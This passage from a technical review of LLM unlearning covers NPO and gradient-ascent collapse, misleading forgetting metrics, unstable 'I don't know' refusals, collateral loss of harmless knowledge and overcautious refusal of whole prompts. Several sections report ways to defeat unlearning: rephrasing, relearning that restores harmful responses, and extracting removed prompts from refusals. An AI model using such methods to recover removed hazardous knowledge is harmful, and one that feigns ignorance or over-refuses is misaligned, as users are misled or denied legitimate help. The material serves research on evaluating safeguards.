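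If a model produces the same word in every context, its answer doesn't depend on the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* by deleting one token of the prompt at a time and measuring how much less likely the model's answer became. In a working model, deleting an important word makes a large difference. When they asked a collapsed model "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", no single deletion made a noticeable difference.

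They attribute this to unlearning penalising every token equally. Only "Samuel Paty" and "killed" relate to the removed fact, but training also disrupts the model's use of "when", "did" and "get", which it needs for almost any question. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with examples and don't test it by exempting common words from the penalty.

A method for coding models gives some indirect support to the idea that sparing common words protects the model. Coding models sometimes invent names of software packages. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) applied NPO only to the tokens of the invented names and trained the model normally on the rest of the text. Inventions fell by 88%, and performance on standard coding tests held up. However, the method differs from ordinary NPO in other ways, so the protection may not come from sparing the common words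 alone.

### What NPO slows down

NPO compares p with q, the probability that the original model gave to the text:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/q)^β)

Each forget text then receives the same push as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

At the start, p equals q and the weight is 1. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.67 when p is a thousand times smaller than q. When p is ten billion times smaller, (p/q)^0.1 is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18, so NPO is still pushing with almost a fifth of its original strength.

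Whether a ten-billion-fold drop is too much depends on the length of the answer, because p and q are probabilities of the whole answer. In a 30-token answer, each token becomes about half as likely, which could be reasonable. In a three-token name, each token becomes more than 2,000 times less likely. For a given β, NPO therefore pushes the individual tokens of short answers much further than those of long ones.

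For a simple two-class model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves them roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. When the model had to forget 20 authors, only NPO with retain-set training achieved meaningful forget quality while preserving most of the model's other abilities, and its wrong answers were fluent. Giving the retain-set training more weight also improved forget quality at first, perhaps because it helped the model keep the ordinary form of an answer while losing the facts.

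But NPO doesn't prevent collapse. Its formula shows that the loss can't fall below zero, although Gu and colleagues describe it as unbounded, like that of gradient ascent. But the loss reaches zero only when p does, so lowering p always reduces the loss. A logarithm also keeps growing, however slowly.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues saved models at five points during training and checked each for meaningless answers and for knowledge they could recover by changing the prompt. The model trained using NPO with a KL term had much recoverable knowledge at first and gave many meaningless answers by the end. The NPO model that Gu and colleagues tested, a version of Zephyr-7B with knowledge of dangerous biology removed, had clearly collapsed, scoring 0% on an instruction-following test where the original scored 99%.

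NPO can also fail to remove the target fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied NPO to a model that had learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Afterwards, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." NPO had made the original sentence unlikely, but that probability had moved to other likely answers, including paraphrases. Gradient ascent had the same effect early in training, until the model collapsed and the paraphrases became unlikely too.

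### When nonsense gets a perfect score

The same researchers also asked a small Llama model about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents. In TOFU, his father is a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, the model answered with the word "always", repeated hundreds of times. They scored it on three measures, where lower values are supposed to mean better forgetting:

- the probability of the correct answer
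- ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording the response reproduces
- an inverted version of TOFU's truth ratio, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over wrong ones

The "always" answer scored 0.00 on all three. A retrained model would score above zero, because even a wrong answer usually repeats some words from the question and has a similar form to the right one, so the zeros only look like perfect forgetting. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with Llama-2 7B in which overlap with the correct answers was 0.91 for the original model, 0.38 for the retrained model and 0.00 after gradient ascent.

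Methods other than plain gradient ascent can also produce degenerate text. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a simpler relative of NPO on 400 forget questions, with and without an added term. None of the models refused, and when they failed, they produced degenerate text. The paper notes that its forget score rewards such text and is "blind to output usability".

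*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) used planted facts to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals information that its final answer no longer does. After a short run of gradient ascent, the planted facts still appeared about 87% of the time in both the reasoning and the answer. After runs at least four times as long, all 360 probes scored zero in both. The paper treats those zeros as uninformative, because a collapsed model can't show where knowledge survives. For the same reason, the near-zero PrivLeak of gradient ascent on the BBC articles was not evidence that the unlearning worked.

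The simplest check is to read the answers. To check large numbers of them, Li, Wang and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 5 for how natural it sounded, separately from how closely it resembled the original. Separate ratings keep both nonsense and paraphrases of the removed fact from being counted as successes.

### Four possible responses

A model may respond to a question about a removed topic with nonsense, a confident false answer, a refusal or an admission that it does not know. Lu and colleagues give an example involving Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author whose father is a radiologist. When asked which of Sullivan's books most clearly shows his father's influence, the original model correctly named *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The retrained model named *The X-Ray of Shadows*, a book that does not exist even in the fiction. A collapsed model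 replied "keen keen keen".

Retrained models commonly invent answers like this, although *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) notes that on TOFU they also answer a considerable share of the questions correctly without having seen them. An objective that only lowers likelihood would instead favor the nonsense, because the original model gave it a log-likelihood of −1.50, compared with −1.00 for the invented title and −0.007 for the correct answer.

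Nonsense is therefore the furthest of the four from retrained behaviour, and it is also useless to the person asking. It can still serve as an intermediate step. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to harmful requests. The system detects this text and replaces it with "I can't answer the instruction." In one set of tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. The user sees a refusal, and the text it replaces contains little of value.

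A confident false answer can be exactly what a retrained model would give. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends such answers by pointing out that the retrained model also makes things up. But this defence covers only the kinds of false answers that a retrained model gives. Ji and colleagues' own method, which subtracts the predictions of a second model that has memorised the forget documents, kept the answers fluent, but after ten passes it led the chatbot to say that Newton was a fictional character, which no plausible retrained model would say.

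A false answer may also hide knowledge that is still there, because a model trained to give wrong answers may learn them without losing the right one. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes to check this with yes-or-no questions about the correct answer, the wrong answers used in training and other wrong answers. A model that has lost the fact should be uncertain about all of these answers, or answer "I don't know".

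A refusal such as "I can't discuss this author" doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. "I don't know" is a claim about the model's knowledge, so it can be false. Retrained models may rarely give either response, since how often they do depends on their ordinary training. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.9% of WMDP's biology questions, though it got about 35% of them wrong in multiple-choice form.

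### Honesty after unlearning

Gu and colleagues argue that a model should admit what it no longer knows. In their definition, an honest unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on retained topics. On forgotten topics, it must no longer have the knowledge, say so, and keep saying so when asked again. It is dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten facts, invents a substitute, or says that it doesn't know and then answers a rephrased or follow-up question.

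This standard is stricter than matching a retrained model, which might often invent answers. In Yoon and colleagues' terms, it is a policy about how the model should behave, added to the deletion.

The researchers tested nine existing methods, mostly on WMDP's biology questions, and none met the standard. When a model refused to answer a question, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as stable if the model said yes or refused again.

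Results for Zephyr-7B, as a share of all the forget questions (%):

| Model | Refused at first | Refused and kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

RMU removed the knowledge well, but afterwards the model almost never answered that it didn't know. Training the model to say "I don't know" produced many refusals, but more than half of them disappeared at the follow-up question. Without RMU first, this training mostly hid the knowledge rather than removing it. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%, although it now refused 15% of the open questions.

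Multiple-choice tests can make a broken model look honest. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and an NPO version of the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced the text of that option with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California", the model still chose it 71.1% of the time, because it had learned to avoid the first four letters. When they shuffled the options in another test, NPO's rate of choosing "I don't know" fell to 19%, about the rate expected from guessing among five options.

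Their remedy, ReVa, changes the model's activations instead of teaching it particular words. They first collected 20 questions that nobody could expect the model to answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They averaged the activations of an RMU model just before it said that it did not know. They then trained the model to produce similar activations on the forget text, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. They kept RMU's protective term for ordinary text.

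ReVa kept accuracy on the dangerous biology questions low, at 30.6%, and hardly changed the score on a general knowledge test. But it worked only after a method like RMU had scrambled the knowledge. Without that step, the model refused 2.4% of the questions and still answered 64.7% correctly.

The refusal rate also fell over longer conversations, from 64.0% in the first round of a five-round test to 25.5% in the last. When "I don't know" was one of the multiple-choice options, the model with RMU and ReVa chose it only about 7% of the time. The remedy makes the model's answers more honest in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't enable the model to reliably identify what knowledge it has lost.

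### Privacy against honesty

The main objection to honest refusals is that they can reveal the removal. Lu and colleagues point out that if a model refuses only questions about the removed data, anyone can see whose data the developer removed. A false answer like those the model gives about people who weren't in its training data hides the removal much better.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) trained models of three sizes to prefer answers like "I don't know" on TOFU's forget questions. It then tried to distinguish their responses to those questions from other responses by how closely they resembled a refusal. The AUC was 0.61 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.73 for the 3-billion one and 0.88 for the 8-billion one, compared with about 0.5 (chance) for a retrained model.

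In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) reconstructed up to 95% of the removed questions using only a model's written answers and a set of retained questions. They always identified the person or organisation concerned. They give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about that patient but refuses a question about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

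An invented answer hides the removal better than a meaningless one, but the user may believe it. Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks, and the model made up a description of it. Someone who reads a convincing description may not look the drug up, as they could after reading "I don't know". False answers can also help attackers. When a coding model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code, which a programmer or an AI agent may then install. Spracklen and colleagues studied package names that models invent in ordinary use, not because of unlearning, but the danger to the user is the same.

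For dangerous capabilities, honesty should usually take priority, since the removal is often public anyway. The choice is harder for private records, because secrecy benefits the person who asked for the deletion while a false answer harms someone else.

One way to reduce the conflict would be to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about any unfamiliar person. Questions about a removed person would then get the same response as questions about someone who was never in the training data. The HIV example would require more, because the model retains other information about the patient and refuses only one question. It would have to respond the same way to questions about any patient's HIV treatment, including patients who never had any.

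## Loss of related knowledge

Removing a model's knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious can also damage its harmless knowledge of virology. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025), the original Zephyr-7B could explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. After unlearning with RMU, its response to the same question began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to – the are (human)". This is collateral forgetting, because a model retrained without the dangerous papers would have kept this knowledge.

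An average over all of MMLU can hide such losses. Thaker and colleagues reprint Li and colleagues' results for RMU on Zephyr:

| MMLU questions | Before RMU (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |

The virology score fell to the level of guessing, but the overall score fell by only one point. Virology makes up 166 of about 14,000 questions, so losing 26.5 points there lowers the overall score by about 0.3.

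Lee, Han and Yun asked Qwen2.5-14B the same virology questions without the answer options. The original model got 34.3% right, compared with 24.7% after RMU and 5.4% after NPO. With 166 questions and a single run of each, the drop after RMU is only about two standard errors. The drop after NPO is clear, but NPO also lowered the model's average on a selection of MMLU subjects from 79.7% to 50.3%, so it damaged more than virology. A version trained to refuse dangerous questions got 21.7% of the virology questions right and refused 48.2%.

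### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues searched in two ways for losses that standard tests miss. They define a "knowledge hole" as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

The researchers built what they call adjacent prompts from words in the forget set. For RMU, they took 200 texts from the biology papers supplied with WMDP, extracted five keywords from each and had a language model write questions based on them. For instance, if a forget text described mixing two substances to make a bomb, an adjacent prompt might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

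To find latent prompts, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model, based on LLaMA-2 7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A valid question that produced gibberish earned the highest score, and an invalid question earned nothing. The second model also got a bonus for variety. The researchers kept only the questions with the highest score.

Removing invalid questions, near-duplicates and questions answerable from the forget texts left 105 adjacent and 75 latent prompts for RMU. A language model graded each response from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant that the response was incomplete or gibberish. Before unlearning, none of the adjacent responses and at most 1% of the latent ones scored 1.

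Results after unlearning (%):

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Adjacent responses graded 1 | Latent responses graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 98.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 89.4 |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with retain-set training and also teaches the model to give irrelevant responses to the forget prompts. The researchers applied it and the two methods above to Mistral-7B, using a forget set of 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. They continued until the model gave no harmful responses to those prompts.

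The researchers selected the latent prompts because they made the model fail, so the 98.7% shows that such questions exist and that the model usually fails them again when they are repeated. It does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The 45.7% is more informative, since the researchers wrote the adjacent prompts without reference to any particular unlearned model. But these questions are built around words from biology papers, so most users would see fewer failures. There are also only 105 of them, so the true rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

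Latent prompts are meant to reach unrelated subjects, but those for RMU were mostly about viruses and vaccines. Those for the other methods covered a wide range of everyday subjects. The gradient ascent model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the LLMU model produced a sentence about the risks of eating raw fish when asked about keeping teeth healthy. RMU's damage therefore seems to stay closer to its target, though its starting model and forget set also differed from those of the other methods. Standard tests did detect some of the wider damage. LLMU lowered Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10.

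LLMU did most of its damage to the model's answers on adjacent prompts late in training. After 600 steps, two of the model's 50 responses to the forget prompts (4%) were still harmful, and its average grade on the adjacent prompts was 7.0. By step 740, training had eliminated the harmful responses but had also cut the average grade by about half, to 3.4. These figures come from a single run. In three runs of a version of LLMU that adjusted all the model's parameters, Ko and colleagues found that the average grade had a standard deviation of about two points.

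### Attempts to fill the holes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the harmless questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU but not RMU. They first trained the unlearned model on the adjacent and latent prompts they had found, either in the ordinary way or by matching the original model's predictions. Then they searched for failures again.

Results of the repair (%):

| Model | Harmful responses to forget prompts | Adjacent responses graded 1 | New latent responses graded 1 |
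|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| LLMU, then ordinary training | 10 | 0 | 65.5 |
| LLMU, then matching the original model | 90 | 0 | 15.0 |

Both versions repaired the model's answers to the adjacent prompts, which were part of the training. The version that matched the original model also left far fewer new gaps in knowledge, but it undid nearly all of the removal.

Next they returned to the original model and repeated the unlearning with a different retain set, made up mostly of 600 latent and 100 adjacent prompts. They did this three times, each time replacing the latent prompts with newly found ones. The model gave no harmful responses after any round. The share of adjacent responses graded 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, but rose to 65.2% in the second and fell to 27.6% in the third. Even on the 600 latent prompts that the first round trained on, the share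 fell only from 89.7% to 62.0%. After every round, the search found new questions that the model failed at least 87% of the time.

Ko and colleagues conclude that removing harmful content persistently trades off against restoring harmless knowledge. The return of harmful responses is good evidence of this trade-off for LLMU. The new holes are weaker evidence, because a search that rewards failures would probably find some in any model, including the original. The swings from round to round are also no larger than the expected variation between runs of LLMU, so they don't show that the later rounds made the model worse.

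### The SARS-CoV-2 test

Thaker and colleagues exposed damage with a much smaller change. In each of a large set of MMLU questions, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19, because the term appears often in the text used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might be correct. A virus is clearly the wrong answer to an algebra question, for example, so the change should make the questions slightly easier. The original Zephyr's accuracy did generally rise.

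After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. Thaker and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or shares of the earlier score, but they must mean points, because they describe the result as near-random. A drop of 28 points from 57.1% leaves about 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while losing 28% of the score would leave about 41%. RMU-LAT, a version of RMU with extra training to resist attacks, fell below chance in every category they report.

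This is overshooting, because a model retrained without the virology papers might not recognise the name but could still answer an algebra question that listed it as an option.

Thaker and colleagues found a related failure when they asked about two of TOFU's invented authors in one prompt, one forgotten and one the model should remember. In their example, a retrained model gave a wrong answer about the first and correctly named the second. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either question, though it did well on the retained questions alone. The method of Liu and colleagues, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, also tended to refuse the whole prompt. Gradient ascent scored nearly the same on the retained questions whether they were asked alone or in a pair, but that score was lower to begin with.

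### Whether newer methods still fail

Newer methods still fail such tests, though some fail less. The method introduced in *RA²* moves the model's activations on forget text towards those of similar ordinary text, whereas RMU moves them in a random direction. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr is asked which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model answered "Chlorophyll". When the researchers added a note before the question saying that the prompt appeared in a biosecurity review and asked for no operational instructions, the RMU model answered "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered correctly. With the same note before a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, the RMU model began a story about people involved in accidents in 2019.

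*RA²* also reports two larger tests. One replaces a wrong answer option with material from the removed field, as Thaker and colleagues did. The other puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an ordinary MMLU question and scores only the answer to the MMLU question.

Accuracy of Zephyr-7B on harmless questions (%), where guessing would score about 25:

| Model | Plain MMLU | One wrong option replaced | After a WMDP question |
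|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| KUDA | 55.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

The figures for KUDA, another method from 2026, come from a separate comparison. Its score on plain MMLU is almost as high as the others', but either change lowers it to the level of guessing. RA² holds up best, though its score still falls about 14 points after a WMDP question. The drop was larger on Qwen3-8B, from 66.6% to 50.6%.

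A variant of RA² shows most clearly how little MMLU reveals. When the researchers reversed the push so that activations moved away from ordinary text, scores on WMDP and plain MMLU hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU questions with one option replaced fell from 57.2% to 24.9%. A developer who ran only WMDP and plain MMLU would have had no reason to prefer either version.

These results conflict with those of Thaker and colleagues on how much RMU's score falls. Replacing an option lowered it by 28 points in their test but only 4 in *RA²*, although both studies started from Zephyr. Random variation between training runs can't explain the gap, because the ten RMU runs in *RA²* had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points on that test. The RMU settings or the questions may have differed. The 4-point drop also somewhat understates the damage, since the same change raised the original model's score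 by 3 points.

A third test in *RA²* changes only a short label. For example, an accounting question about valuing inventory appears once under "general biology" and once under "biosecurity risk". With the "biosecurity risk" label, the original model scored 53.1%, RMU 50.2% and RMU-LAT 42.3%. The scores from single runs are all multiples of 1/64, so the test probably has only 64 questions, and RMU's loss is about two questions. A short label seems to lower RMU's score much less than a whole question about pathogens does.

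### Models that handle images

The same kind of damage appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 6,128 unsafe pairs of images and questions, on subjects such as weapons and fraud. They tested the models with harmless prompts that shared the form of the removed responses but not their subject. GPT-4o extracted the outline of a harmful response, such as a list of steps, or an innocent phrase, such as "fill A with B", and used it to build a prompt about a subject like baking or gardening. The researchers checked all 800 prompts by hand and did not select prompts because they made the models fail.

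Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where MMVet is a general test of image understanding and answer quality runs from 1 to 10:

| Model | Harmful responses (%) | MMVet | Answer quality on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0 | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 5.4 | 23.4 | 3.96 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.07 |

RMU left the model almost unable to respond to these prompts, although its MMVet score rose slightly. But accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.7% on another general test, which uses blind people's questions about their photographs. RMU had much the same effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, lowering answer quality from 7.19 to 1.19. Because nobody selected these prompts for failure, they are better evidence of widespread damage than Ko and colleagues' latent prompts. However, they are still unusual, and many require the model to reuse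 specific phrases.

SPAR, the researchers' proposed repair, is meant to exclude general patterns of language from the removal. It also trains the model on the forget responses after masking the words that carry the content. SPAR worked very well on LLaVA, but only with the right settings. With a third of the usual weight on the retained material, answer quality fell to 3.24, and with three times the usual weight, harmful responses returned to 66.7%.

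Repairing Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SPAR raised its rate of harmful responses from 17% to 80%. You et al. suspect that SPAR failed to separate the model's tendency to refuse from general patterns of language, which weakened its safety training. Turning off the part of SPAR that excludes general patterns lowered the rate to 18.7%, still no better than the original model's.

All these prompts test patterns in text. The researchers leave open whether forgetting pictures of weapons also makes a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

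### Lost knowledge and blocked knowledge

When a model fails a harmless question, the knowledge may be gone, or something in the prompt may be preventing the model from using it. The chlorophyll example is clearly the second case, because the RMU model answered the plain question correctly, and adding a note about biosecurity to the prompt can't have erased that knowledge.

The simplest way to tell erasure from blocking is to ask the same question with and without a possible trigger. The SARS-CoV-2 test does this across a large part of MMLU. The RMU model scored 57.1% on the original questions. Erasure would have lowered that score too, so nearly all of the 28-point loss must come from blocking. The same reasoning applies to the prompts that begin with a WMDP question.

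The test is much less useful for questions about the removed field itself. RMU's 25.9% on virology could mean that the model has lost its knowledge of the subject, or that words such as "virus" disrupt its processing of any question that contains them. It is hard to ask about virology without such words. The adjacent prompts have the same problem because they were built from keywords in the forget texts. The image models allow a better test. An evaluator could ask for the same cake recipe in ordinary language, and a good answer would show that the borrowed phrases caused the problem.

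Further training can also help distinguish lost knowledge from blocked knowledge, provided the training material doesn't contain the answers. Ko and colleagues ran such a test by accident when they repaired the LLMU model by training it to match the original model's predictions on harmless questions. The rate of harmful responses to the forget prompts returned to 90%. Harmless questions could hardly have taught the model that much about drugs and weapons, so most of the harmful knowledge must still have been there. The recovery on the adjacent prompts is less informative, because the model had just trained on them and may have relearned the answers.

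A sharper test would retrain the model on only part of what it seems to have lost. For example, an evaluator could train an RMU model on half the topics in introductory virology and test it on the other half. The knowledge was probably blocked if scores on the untrained topics also recover, and more likely lost if they stay at chance. The evaluator could also record how much training recovery takes, which Glarou and Jaggi used to measure how well medical knowledge stayed removed.

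For a user, blocked knowledge can be as useless as lost knowledge, and harder to notice. A model may work well for weeks, then fail on a long document because one paragraph mentions a pathogen. The user could fix this by deleting that paragraph, but only if they knew it was the cause. Blocking also makes the removal detectable, because an outsider could insert different technical terms into easy questions and see which ones make the model fail.

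### Losses the developer may have wanted

Some loss of knowledge near a dangerous topic may be an intended safety margin rather than collateral forgetting, and the two are hard to tell apart. Lee, Han and Yun reduced Qwen2.5-14B's activations on the MMLU virology questions and WMDP's biology questions to two dimensions, and found that 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP questions.

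Ko and colleagues tried to exclude intended losses by having GPT-4o mini discard every question that a forget text could help to answer. For RMU, this filter and the check for invalid questions left only 105 of the 1,000 adjacent prompts and 359 of the 1,627 latent ones, before deduplication. The researchers suggest that the filter removed so many because the biology papers contain a lot of harmless text. It must therefore have discarded many questions that a developer would want the model to answer, so the total collateral forgetting could be larger than the study shows.

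But the filter may also have kept some questions that a developer would want to block. It compared the questions with the forget set, which the study defines as 200 texts, while RMU was meant to remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge. The latent prompts included questions about viral genetics, which could belong to that field even if none of the 200 texts contains the answers. The question about how virology relates to other sciences is clearly harmless. A biosecurity expert would need to decide whether the more technical ones should be blocked, preferably before seeing which ones the model fails.

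The objection doesn't apply to most of the trigger tests. No developer removing knowledge of pathogens wants the model to fail an algebra question because one of the options names a virus, or to fail to name a plant pigment because of a note about biosecurity. The objection also doesn't apply to the image models' failures on prompts about baking.

The best check on the harder cases would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. *RA²* uses two models from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove dual-use biology. Both should be able to answer harmless questions, so an unlearned model that behaves differently from both on those questions has probably suffered unnecessary damage. On 3,000 MMLU questions, each preceded by a WMDP question, RA²'s answer probabilities were closer to the pair's than any other unlearning method's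 were. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which can distort distances. Counting the harmless questions that the filtered model gets right and the unlearned model gets wrong would measure the damage more directly.

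## Why nearby knowledge is lost, and whether the loss can be avoided

Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology damages its knowledge of virology more than its knowledge of history, because the model uses many of the same parameters for dangerous biology and virology. The same effect occurs in linear regression, one of the simplest models with shared parameters, where a short calculation gives the size of the damage.

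### Gradient ascent in a linear model

A linear model represents each example as a list of numbers x and predicts θ · x, where θ is the list of parameters. The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. If the squares of the numbers in each example's list add up to 1, the inner product of two examples lies between −1 and 1 and measures how similar they are.

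Let f be the example to forget and e the model's error on it, meaning its prediction minus the correct answer. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is e × f, so one step of gradient ascent with step size η gives:

new θ = θ + η × e × f

The prediction at any other point x therefore changes by:

η × e × (f · x)

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the error at f is 0.5. The prediction for an example with similarity 0.9 moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, and for one with similarity 0.1 it moves by 0.005. The prediction at f also moves away from the correct answer, so the error there grows by 10% with each step. Each step therefore moves every prediction 10% more than the previous step did.

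| Steps | Error at f | Total change at similarity 0.9 | Total change at similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 5.8 |

The similar example is always affected nine times as much as the dissimilar one. But after 50 steps, even the dissimilar example has moved eight times as far as the similar one had after 10. This is the linear counterpart of the collapse that gradient ascent causes in language models.

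Retraining without a typical example would change the model far less than gradient ascent does. In a regression with 5,000 examples and 10 features, it raises the error on that example by about 0.2%. Gradient ascent exceeds this increase within the first step, and nearly all the later movement is overshooting.

Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that, with a large training set, the extra squared error on a retained example, compared with a retrained model, is proportional to the square of the example's inner product with f. The extra error is therefore 81 times as large for an example whose inner product with f is 0.9 as for one whose inner product is 0.1.

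### Random labels and retain-set training

Dolgova and Stich also analyse random relabelling, which trains the model on the forget set with labels chosen by coin flips. They use logistic regression, which turns θ · x into a probability for one of two classes, and assume at least as many features as examples. Training pulls the model's predictions for the forget examples towards 50%. The prediction for a retained example moves with them to the extent that a combination of forget examples can reproduce its features. If training also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, as is common, and runs long enough, the model predicts 50% for every input.

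Adding retain-set training solves only part of the problem. In the limit of long training and very little shrinkage, the model agrees with the retrained one on every retained example, but not on new inputs. Suppose the retrained model has θ · x = 2.0 for a new input, which gives a probability of 88%, and 0.8 of the 2.0 comes from features that the input shares with the forget set. After relabelling and retain-set training, only 1.2 remains, and the probability is 77%. If the same holds for language models, a good score on the retain set is weak evidence of how well a model will answer new questions on a neighbouring subject.

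### Tests on image classifiers

On handwritten digits, both methods behaved much as the theory predicts. After Dolgova and Stich removed the nines, the network lost the most accuracy on the digits it represents most like a nine. In a harder test, they removed half of the pictures of couches, one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

Accuracy after removing half of the couches (%), averaged over five runs:

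| Network | Removed couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random relabelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent erased too little about the removed couches and too much about the retained ones. The network then performed about equally well on both groups, so the method had hardly distinguished between them. The average over all retained images fell by only 1.3 points and barely reflected the damage to the retained couches.

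The results for random relabelling fit the theory less well. This version took about as long to run as ordinary training on the retained images, so it almost certainly included such training. In that case, the theory predicts that accuracy recovers on retained couch images and falls on new ones, but it fell by 11 points on the retained images and did not fall on the new ones. This may be because the theorem describes the end point of very long training, while these runs lasted 20 passes. The damage was also less local. Accuracy over all retained images fell by more than 5 points, about as much as after ordinary training on those images alone.

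How much nearby knowledge is lost also depends on how the developer chooses the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed 5,000 random images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with a method that resets the 30% of parameters most important to those images and retrains them on the remaining images. Accuracy fell by 0.49 points over all retained images, but by only 0.31 points on the nearest neighbours of the removed ones. The researchers suggest that these neighbours are typical images with many others like them, so the network easily relearns them. Removing half of a class leaves fewer similar images to relearn from, and removing a whole field of knowledge may leave almost no similar examples.

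### When no small step avoids a loss

A developer would like each update to raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when this is impossible. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the average loss on the forget and retain sets. They require an update of length at most R that raises the forget loss by at least Q and does not raise the retain loss. To a first approximation, no such update exists if and only if:

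g_r · g_f > √(‖g_r‖² ‖g_f‖² − Q² ‖g_r‖² / R²)

The bars denote the length of a gradient. The left-hand side is their measure of hardness. It is large when parameter changes that help the model on the retain set also help it on the forget set. In the linear example, it equals the inner product of f and x, multiplied by the errors at both points.

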